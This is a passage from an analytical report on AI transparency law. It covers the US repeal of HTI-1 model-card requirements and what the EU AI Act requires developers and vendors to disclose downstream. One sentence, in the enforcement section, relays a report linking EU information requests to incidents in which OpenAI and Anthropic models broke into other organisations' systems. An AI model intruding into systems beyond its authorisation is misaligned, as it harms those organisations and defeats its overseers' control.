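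The figure covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, and the totals don't show how much of it comes from ending the model cards. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) put the savings from the original proposal at $1.53 billion, almost the same amount, even though that version would have removed 20 more criteria. The changes common to both versions, including the end of the model cards, may account for most of the savings. But ONC may also have changed its method or assumptions between the two estimates.

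When ONC adopted HTI-1, it predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that more sensitive sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. HTI-5 as a whole would save $108.1 million a year, or about $1.1 billion over ten years before discounting. If a little over a third of the predicted sepsis savings had been real, the source attributes would have been worth more than everything HTI-5 saves.

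ONC now says that those benefits "are not being realized" and that it has found no research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. The original prediction was speculative, since it depended on hospitals reading the attributes and then switching to better models. But ONC rejected a ten-year forecast after less than one year, when hospitals would have had little time to review or replace their tools. California similarly said that the lack of published research did not justify abandoning transparency.

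California also objected that ONC had considered the burden on vendors but not the burden repeal would place on hospitals. A vendor can write one card for all its customers, but if hundreds of hospitals each have to request and negotiate for the same information, some of the vendors' savings become costs for hospitals.

ONC's claim about innovation has even less evidence behind it. ONC said vendors had told it that the requirements were burdensome and held back AI development, and according to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule repeats that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. California replied that transparency could speed up innovation, because hospitals are more likely to adopt tools they trust and developers can share test results more easily. Both effects are plausible, but neither ONC nor California estimated the size of the effect it claimed.

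### A duty that bound only certified vendors

Vendors also objected that the rule was unfair. The EHR Association told ONC that it was "simply unacceptable" to impose these duties on certified record software but not on similar tools made by many other technology companies. ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to treat similar products alike. It had tried to encourage more consistent disclosure through HTI-1 and work with other agencies.

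This argument has some merit. The duty depended on the sales channel, so the rule could have encouraged developers to avoid the channel where buyers got the most information.

California answered that ONC should not lower its requirements to a "lowest common denominator". It noted that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole market. The rule left out many companies, but judging by Chang and colleagues' survey, it covered the most common source of predictive tools.

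ONC's remaining reason was that other rules should deal with safety and bias. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC pointed to the Food and Drug Administration and to the federal rule against discrimination in health care. However, many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the anti-discrimination rule puts duties on the hospital, which must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use factors such as race or age. California argued that removing the cards would make this harder, because it is the vendor that knows what goes into the model. Relying on the anti-discrimination rule therefore leaves the hospital responsible for finding out something it may be unable to learn alone.

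California also objected on legal grounds, citing court decisions that held that a president's order does not excuse an agency from giving adequate reasons for changing a rule. ONC relied partly on Trump's order on AI, but it also gave other reasons, so the objection would be decisive only if those proved inadequate.

Vendors welcomed the final rule in general terms. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but was still evaluating the text. Its statement does not mention model cards. The association also welcomed ONC's decision to drop some proposals that had worried its members, so vendors did not want deregulation in every area.

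### Could a small hospital get the information by contract?

The final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). WEDI had asked ONC to keep those requirements and had also opposed the changes to decision support, TechTarget reported, but ONC followed only the first recommendation.

A common argument for making security a certification requirement is that small hospitals cannot obtain it by contract. A rural hospital with 25 beds may have no lawyer who specialises in software, and a vendor with hundreds of customers has little reason to change its product or terms for one. Certification gives that hospital the same minimum protection as a large university hospital.

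Much of this also applies to model information. The small hospital has no more power to demand error rates for elderly patients than to demand encryption. The law also holds the hospital responsible for protecting patient records and for the factors a model uses, though the vendor largely controls both. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling", and a small hospital with little bargaining power is the kind of customer that most needs a minimum standard.

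But a model card has no effect until somebody at the hospital reads it and acts, whereas a security feature such as encryption protects patients even if nobody there understands it. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, smaller hospitals were less likely to check their models, so the hospitals least able to obtain a card by contract are probably also the least able to use one. It is also easier to test whether software encrypts a record than whether a card describes a model accurately.

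These differences are a good argument against expecting a small hospital to evaluate 31 items, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, because a small hospital can benefit when others read the disclosures. If vendors had to publish their cards, a university hospital or an independent researcher could study the one for the sepsis score and warn everyone else about a problem. HTI-1 did not require publication, but ONC could have replaced the list with a shorter public document covering a tool's intended patients, its results in outside tests and its known failures.

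## What must a model developer tell the companies that build on its model under EU law?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required a developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to give documentation to companies that build products on the model. The developer does not have to give anything similar to those companies' customers, and the list of required contents does not include test results. HTI-1, by contrast, required a platform vendor to describe the training data of a language model that another company had trained, but gave the vendor no right to get that description from the developer.

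### What Article 53 requires

The duty covers only general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language. Of the hospital's four tools, only the note summariser clearly contains such a model. The sepsis score and the readmission score each do a single task, so their developers have no duties under Article 53. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act also binds companies outside the EU if they put a model on the EU market.

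Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a model developer to give information to companies that build on its model, which the Act calls downstream providers. Here, the downstream provider is the platform vendor. The duty also covers companies that "intend to integrate" the model (European Commission, *Article 53*), so a vendor can ask for the information while it is still comparing models. Article 53 separately requires the developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

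The documentation must give the vendor a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable the vendor to comply with its own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items listed in Annex XII. *Recital 101*, part of the Act's preamble, says vendors need to understand a model to build it into their products and to meet their duties under "this or other regulations". Article 53, the operative text, mentions only duties under the AI Act. A vendor that needs information to comply with medical device law, for example, therefore has support in the preamble but not in Article 53.

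The table below lists everything in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, with invented entries for the language model inside the note summariser.

| Item in Annex XII | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Writing, translating and summarising text; chat assistants and document tools |
| Acceptable use policy | No medical diagnosis without human review |
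| Release date and methods of distribution | March 2026; customers reach the model on the developer's servers |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Can search databases that the customer connects |
| Versions of relevant software | Version 4 of the developer's programming library |
| Architecture and number of parameters | A transformer, the usual design for language models; 1.2 trillion parameters |
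| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out |
| Licence | Commercial terms, with no access to the weights |
| Technical means needed to integrate the model | A programming interface and a guide to using it |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | About 700 pages in and 50 pages out |
| Data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and curation | Public web pages, licensed books and text written by other models; duplicates removed |

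These entries would help an engineer connect the model to the record software, but they would not show how often the model leaves an allergy out of a summary or whether it does worse on long records. No item in Annex XII requires error rates, results for different groups of people or known weaknesses.

But the list is only a minimum, and the requirement of a good understanding also applies. A developer that filled in every item but kept quiet about a serious known weakness would arguably break the law. However, the Act does not define a good understanding. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a developer that reports strong performance across many tasks and adds only general caveats about limitations. It is hard to say whether that developer has complied.

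### What regulators can get that vendors cannot

Developers must also keep fuller documentation for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(a) requires this documentation to cover how the developer trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. *Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists the minimum contents.

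Annex XI has two sections. The first applies to all developers of general-purpose models. Besides most of what vendors get, it covers:

- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for;
- the amount of data, its scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained and selected it;
- methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases in the data;
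- the computing power and time that training took, and the model's energy consumption.

The other section applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. Their developers must describe their evaluations of the model, including the results, the measures used and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and any later training meant to change its behaviour.

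The drafting leaves some doubt about whether developers of less capable models must document evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) requires these results from every developer, but Annex XI lists them only for models with systemic risk. A vendor has no express right to see them in either case.

Almost everything in Annex XII, the list for vendors, also appears in Annex XI, the list for authorities. Punzi and colleagues call Annex XII a strict subset, but a few practical items, such as software versions and the maximum size of inputs, appear only there. The difference between the lists suggests that legislators expected vendors mainly to make a component work and authorities to judge whether it is safe. A vendor whose product falls in a high-risk category has to do both.

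### The Code of Practice and its form

The Act does not specify how a developer should present this information, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published on 10 July 2025, does. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out a Model Documentation Form that combines both annexes, with boxes showing who may receive each entry. Developers who sign the Code must record the information listed in the form, but they may use another layout.

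| Information in the form | Platform vendor | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and its versions, and of any general-purpose model it is adapted from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges | Figure to two significant digits |
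| Broad types and origins of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject areas, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Order of magnitude | Figure to two significant digits |
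| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these choices are hard to justify by what each recipient needs. The vendor of a note summariser would learn that the training data included web pages, but not how much medical text or Dutch it contained. The form has a field for a general description of subject areas and languages (200 words recommended), but only authorities may see it. A sentence about languages seems unlikely to reveal much to a competitor.

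The form also has no field for test results or known limitations, even for the AI Office. Authorities have to rely on Article 53(1)(a) for test results and, for models with systemic risk, on a separate chapter of the Code. For vendors, the closest entry to a warning covers the kinds of systems suited to the model. The developer may list either the systems the model can go into or those it should not go into, so it can complete the entry without including any warnings.

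The form requires the model's name and version, which HTI-1's list of 31 attributes omitted. Signatories must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions of it for ten years after the model goes on the market. These records would help a vendor investigate a faulty summary from two years ago. But the chapter does not require signatories to give notice before a change, so a vendor may learn of an update only when its product starts to behave differently.

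Vendors receive their part of the form without having to ask for each item. Authorities must request theirs, and receive only what is strictly necessary for their work. Signatories must publish contact details for requests. If a vendor asks for more information it needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, or to comply with the Act, the developer must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

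The right to ask questions is probably more useful to a vendor than the form. A vendor could ask how often the model invents facts when it summarises long documents, which no entry on the form covers. However, the developer can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and it can dispute whether the vendor needs the answer. The commitment to provide information also doesn't clearly oblige a developer to run a test it has never run.

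### Who has signed, and what happens to those who have not?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Article 53 applies to developers whether or not they sign the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must still give vendors the Annex XII information and enable them to have a good understanding of the model, and it must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing makes compliance simpler to demonstrate, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for doing so. Signing does not give a developer immunity, because under the Code's transparency chapter,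 following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

For a vendor choosing between two models, whether the developer has signed the transparency chapter may matter mainly when the vendor has follow-up questions. The vendor can cite the 14-day limit for answering them if the developer has signed, but the Act itself sets no deadline. The vendor has a legal right to documentation in either case.

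### Open-source models and trade secrets

Developers of some open models do not have to prepare documentation for vendors or for the authorities. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. A developer that publishes the weights but restricts what people may do with them probably does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and developers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

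One reasonable argument for this exemption is that anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, test it as much as they like and keep using the same version after the developer releases a new one. Punzi and colleagues note that open models also allow some kinds of analysis that closed ones do not, such as measuring how much each feature of a job application contributed to a score. But weights don't reveal what was in the training data, and a vendor that uses an exempt model has less right to be told how the developer produced it.

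For closed models, secrecy is the main limit on what a developer must tell vendors. Article 53(1)(b) applies "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and a developer can rely on this clause when a vendor asks for details. The provision on documentation for authorities has no such clause, but anyone who obtains information under Article 53 must handle it under the Act's confidentiality rules.

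Oliver and Bommasani state in their introduction that anyone who receives information contained in the form must respect its confidentiality and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A cautious vendor might therefore hesitate to forward a developer's answer to a hospital, even if the hospital would find it useful and it contains nothing obviously secret.

### When did enforcement start?

The duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models that were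 already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, so vendors whose products use an older model may have to wait until then for the information the developer owes them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

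In October, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described information requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests those two companies received to incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law. None of these accounts mentions a check on whether developers give vendors adequate documentation.

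Vendors can raise that problem themselves. Article 89 gives them a right to complain to the European Commission about a developer, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. A vendor has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the complaint. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. Even so, a small vendor may be reluctant to complain, because the developer might guess who had complained and could raise the vendor's prices or end its access to the model.

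### Do vendors get enough to meet their own duties?

Punzi and colleagues argue that they do not. Their study considers a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read applications, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The Act classes recruitment as high-risk, so the company that builds such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

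The researchers turned those requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the company can see the whole computation behind an applicant's score, including the parts that another firm's components perform. Another is whether it has identified events in outside systems that could cause errors, such as an update to the language model. A company using a closed model may be unable to answer either question fully, but it remains legally responsible for the assessment.

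The paper concludes that Annex XII is too general to supply the missing evidence and that access to the kind of detail in Annex XI would help. It argues, citing Veale and Quintais (2025), that the Code leaves most of the problem unsolved, and cites Ebers and Vargas Penagos (2025) on how trade secrecy further limits the evidence available to vendors. It also cites Engler and Renda's 2022 analysis of how the Act divides duties along the supply chain, which was written before the text was final. Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar view, arguing that vendors have few procedures for demanding more specific information. The new complaints channel gives them one, but it cannot settle what a "good understanding" means until the Commission starts deciding cases.

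This argument rests mostly on the wording of the law. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies of their questions to later work, so their paper does not establish how many of them a typical vendor could not answer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, no vendor can fail a required assessment because a developer withheld information.

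Vendors can also gather a lot of evidence without the developer's help. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing a detail from an application to see whether the score changes, or submitting similar applications from people of different backgrounds. The note summariser's vendor would probably learn more about missed allergies by checking a few hundred summaries against the full records than by reading a description of the training method.

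Testing has limits, though. If the model scores 95% on a public set of medical questions, it may have memorised the answers from its training data, and only the developer can check whether they were there. The developer may also have seen failures that are too rare to appear in a vendor's test of a few hundred summaries but occur regularly across millions of requests.

Developers have two main reasons to resist a longer list, and the first is secrecy. Any company that intends to build on a model can ask for the documentation, so a fact given to all vendors would soon reach competitors. This is a strong reason to protect training methods and data selection, and Punzi and colleagues accept that restrictions based on trade secrets may be proportionate. It is a much weaker reason to withhold test results, because competitors can usually buy access to a model and test it themselves. Some developers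 also publish results voluntarily in system cards, their long public reports on a model's abilities and risks.

The other reason is the burden on developers, who cannot study every product that vendors might build on their models. Recital 101 reflects this concern by calling for "proportionate" transparency. The objection is fair when a vendor wants tests designed around its own product, but it has less force when the information already exists. A developer that has prepared evaluation results for the AI Office could send a version to vendors with little extra work.

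Giving vendors everything listed in Annex XI would therefore be awkward, because it would reveal some real secrets and include facts, such as energy consumption, that are irrelevant to whether a shortlist is fair. It would be better to add a few items to Annex XII on test results, known failures, the languages and subjects in the training data, and notice of changes. The Commission could do this without a new law, because Article 53 empowers it to amend both annexes as technology develops.

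### The note summariser in a European hospital

Suppose the record software vendor sells the note summariser to a hospital in the EU, using a closed language model whose developer has signed the Code. Before choosing the model, the vendor can obtain the developer's entries on intended uses, input size, software requirements and the broad origins of the data. It can then ask about anything the form omits, such as performance on long documents in Dutch, and expect an answer within 14 days. If the developer says it has never tested this, the vendor knows it must run the tests itself.

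Under Annex XII, the vendor gets more information than it would have under HTI-1, but less than HTI-1 required it to give American hospitals. The annex does not cover the demographic make-up of the training data or measures of validity and fairness.

The hospital has no right to the developer's documentation under Article 53, because the developer's duty to disclose is only to companies that build the model into an AI system and to the authorities. The hospital could write to the contact address that the developer must publish, but the developer would not have to send the form. The hospital also cannot use the complaints channel for vendors, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints from the public, excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55.

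The hospital can read the public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A publisher, for example, may find its website listed there. But the hospital will not learn from the summary whether the model handles drug doses reliably. It depends on the vendor for that information, through a contract or, if the summariser counts as a high-risk system, through the instructions for use that the vendor must supply.

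## What must the platform tell the deployer under EU law, and when do the roles change?

The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk AI systems to give deployers instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight. This duty will apply from December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools and from August 2028 for medical devices. The Act gives deployers of other systems no comparable right. A deployer can also take on the vendor's legal duties unintentionally, for example by using a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants.

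### Providers and deployers

Article 3 of the Act defines providers and deployers. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then puts the system or model on the market, or the system into service, under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that builds a screening tool and puts it into service under its own name for its own recruiters is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

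One product can have two providers: for the hospital's note summariser, the model developer is the provider of the language model, and the record software company is the provider of the finished system. Only the system's provider has any duty to the hospital. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product, but the Act has no role called "fine-tuner", so a company that adapts someone else's model has to work out for itself which of the legal roles it holds.

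### Which systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. First, it may have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. Second, it may be a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

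A vendor may decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by date. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants remains high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

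The vendor makes this judgement first, and an authority may never review it. A hospital's or employer's right to information therefore depends on the vendor's own classification. American hospitals similarly depended on vendors to decide which tools were predictive DSIs.

### What the instructions for use must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the full list. The entries below, for a tool that ranks job applicants, are invented.

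| Required information | Sample entry | Always required? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Name and address of the recruitment software company | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Ranks applications for office jobs in Dutch and English; a recruiter decides whom to interview | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the measures used and anything likely to affect them | Left 10% of qualified applicants off the shortlist in tests; does worse on scanned documents | Yes |
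| Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | Recruiters who never read low-ranked applications may exclude people with career breaks | Yes |
| The system's ability to explain its output | Shows which job requirements most affected each score | Where applicable |
| Performance for particular people or groups | Left out 9% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women | When appropriate |
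| Input data needed, or other relevant facts about training and test data | Needs the full application as text; test data came from three countries | When appropriate |
| Help with interpreting the output | A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well | Where applicable |
| Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | The company updates the model twice a year and repeats the same tests | If any |
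| Human oversight measures | The recruiter reads the application before seeing the score | Yes |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Runs in a web browser; the company supports each version for two years | Yes |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | The employer can export every score with its date | Where relevant |

These entries are much more useful to a deployer than the ones a vendor receives under Annex XII, because they include test results and known risks. They also describe the finished system, so the recruitment software company can't simply copy the language model developer's scores into the instructions. Its own prompts and filters affect how well the product ranks people.

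The main weakness of Article 13 is that it requires results for particular groups only "when appropriate". Those results seem clearly appropriate for a recruitment tool, but a vendor with none to report might argue otherwise. HTI-1 let vendors leave some attributes blank but required the software to show users that they were missing, whereas Article 13 does not require vendors to disclose omissions.

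Article 13 also does not prescribe a measure of accuracy, or require tests by outsiders or at the deployer's own site. Like HTI-1, it does not require the vendor to name the underlying model. But unlike the duty to inform vendors under Article 53, it has no exception for trade secrets, so a vendor that withheld an error rate as confidential would have a weak case.

The instructions must accompany the system, which suggests that a deployer might see them only after buying it. For most Annex III systems, deployers should be able to read them earlier, because Annex VIII requires providers to put their instructions into a public EU database. An employer could then compare several recruitment tools before choosing one. Medical devices that are high-risk only through the product route do not have to appear in that database, so a hospital may need to ask for the instructions during the purchase.

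Few outsiders will check what vendors write about Annex III systems. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, does its own assessment. A deployer that receives poor instructions can complain to the national authority under Article 85, which lets any person or organisation report a suspected infringement.

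### What the deployer must do with them

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as deployer, to take technical and organisational measures to use the system as the instructions describe. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It may organise its own staff and resources for oversight, and the instructions do not override its duties under other laws.

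The employer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, which only works if they are specific. It can check the system against a stated error rate, for example, but not against "performance may vary." A small employer may still struggle to use an error rate.

Suppose the instructions state that the tool leaves 10% of qualified applicants off the shortlist. The employer rechecks 50 qualified applicants and finds that the tool left out 9 (18%). If the true rate were 10%, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the employer can't be sure that anything is wrong. If it had rechecked 200 and found 36 left out, also 18%, that probability would be less than one in a thousand. An employer that hires ten people a year will never have enough cases, but the vendor could pool results from all its customers.

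Article 26 supports such pooling by requiring deployers to pass relevant information back to the provider. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Other customers may not hear about the problem, although Article 20 requires a provider to inform deployers, where applicable, when it corrects or withdraws a non-compliant system.

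Making deployers follow instructions also gives vendors a reason to write cautious ones. A vendor could tell recruiters to verify every score independently, knowing that employers who bought the tool to save time won't do so, and then blame the employer for any unfair rejection. The requirement that instructions be clear and relevant to deployers offers some protection. But it is hard to know how much defensive language authorities or courts will accept until they have considered actual instructions.

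Some deployers of Annex III systems, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the assessment must describe the intended use, the people affected, the specific risks and how oversight will follow the instructions. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a template until January (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A city council that uses a recruitment tool would struggle to describe the risks to applicants without good instructions from the vendor.

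### What if the system is not high-risk?

Deployers of other systems have no right under the Act to error rates, training data, known failures or notice of updates. Articles 13 and 26 do not apply to them, and under Article 53, only companies that build on the model are entitled to the model developer's documentation. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. This duty covers their own staff and people who operate AI on their behalf, so a vendor does not have to train its customers.

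An employer can still negotiate for information in the contract, and it may have rights under data protection or medical device law. The vendor must also tell people in certain cases that they are dealing with AI, or mark AI-generated content, but neither duty gives a deployer evidence of how well a product works.

When a vendor has decided that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, the deployer can look up the system's entry in the EU database. The entry was going to include a short summary of the vendor's reasons, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed that requirement. The vendor still has to name the exception it relies on and document its full assessment. National authorities can request the assessment, but deployers can't.

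There is a good argument for exempting ordinary tools, because a spelling checker doesn't need a document about fundamental rights, and requiring one for every product would burden small companies for little benefit. But the high-risk categories depend on a product's purpose, so a system can fall outside them and still cause serious harm. For example, a hospital's note summariser might count as an office tool but could still harm a patient by omitting an allergy.

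### How a deployer can become the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three situations in which another organisation takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
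- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one such as a chat assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Deployers therefore have a reason to read the entry on planned changes in the instructions. If the vendor has assessed the recruitment tool with shortlist cut-offs between 50 and 80, an employer that moves the cut-off from 60 to 70 is probably not making a substantial modification. An employer risks making one if it connects a new component to score applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, and EU law largely prohibits emotion recognition at work in any case.

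In these situations, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, a duty that the Digital Omnibus made more precise. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. An organisation that takes over the provider's duties therefore has an express right to learn about known failures, a right that Annex XII does not give to a vendor building on a language model.

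This right has a large exception. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor of a general office assistant can therefore forbid high-risk uses in its terms, and it then does not have to cooperate with a customer that ignores the ban. The exception probably doesn't help the vendor of a recruitment tool that another company rebrands or modifies, because that tool was high-risk from the start.

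It is reasonable not to make a company help with a use it has forbidden, particularly when helping would involve its technical documentation. But the exception leaves a careless deployer with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The lawful course for the deployer is then to stop using the system for that purpose.

datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports one important limit on such disclaimers. Under the Commission's draft, a vendor cannot escape high-risk status by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if the way it presents the product promotes that use. The vendor would then have been the provider of a high-risk system all along, and would owe its customers full instructions.

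### The written agreement with suppliers

A platform vendor can be responsible for instructions that it can't complete alone. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies something the system uses or integrates. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

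The original article listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Digital Omnibus added "AI model", which makes clear that the developer of a language model inside a recruitment product is covered. It also added breaches of this duty, and of the duty to cooperate with a new provider, to the infringements that can be fined, with the same maximum as for model developers. Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

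The agreement can require much more than Annex XII does. If the recruitment software company needs the model's error rates on Dutch text to write accurate instructions, the Act requires the parties to specify how the company will get them. This partly answers Punzi and colleagues' complaint that vendors are responsible for assessments they lack the evidence to complete.

A small vendor may still have little choice but to accept a large developer's standard terms. The AI Office may publish free model contract terms that small vendors could cite in negotiations, but developers would not have to use them.

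Trade secrets are another likely point of dispute. Article 25(5) protects them under the paragraphs on new providers and product manufacturers, but does not mention the paragraph on written agreements. This looks like a drafting error, because the paragraph on manufacturers doesn't require anyone to hand over information. Under the Act's preamble, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, so a developer will probably rely on the preamble.

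The employer is not a party to the agreement and has no right to see it. The employer benefits only if the vendor uses what it learns to write better instructions.

### When does changing a model make a company its provider?

Platform vendors often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on their own examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the Act's duties for model developers to much larger changes, though in theory the duties could have applied to every vendor that fine-tunes. As a rough test, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

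Suppose a developer used 10^25 computing operations to train a language model with 100 billion parameters. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A recruitment software company trains the model further on a million old job applications of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so a billion tokens in all. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

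6 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 6 × 10^20 operations

This is 0.006% of the original computing power. The company would have to do more than 5,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide substitute figures for vendors that cannot be expected to know or estimate how much computing power the developer used. The figure is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times what the recruitment software company used.

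The European Commission accepts that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold, and that companies above it need only document their own modification. The original developer may still have duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the developer's own later training never creates a new model in this sense, because the threshold applies only to companies further down the chain.

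The threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for large developers, but it is based on the computing power used to modify a model, not on how much the model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on a million job applications that reflect a company's past preference for men could noticeably change whom the model ranks highly, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the original. If the recruitment software company licensed this fine-tuned model to a rival, Article 53 would not require it to describe those applications. The rival would have to get that information through a written agreement under Article 25(4).

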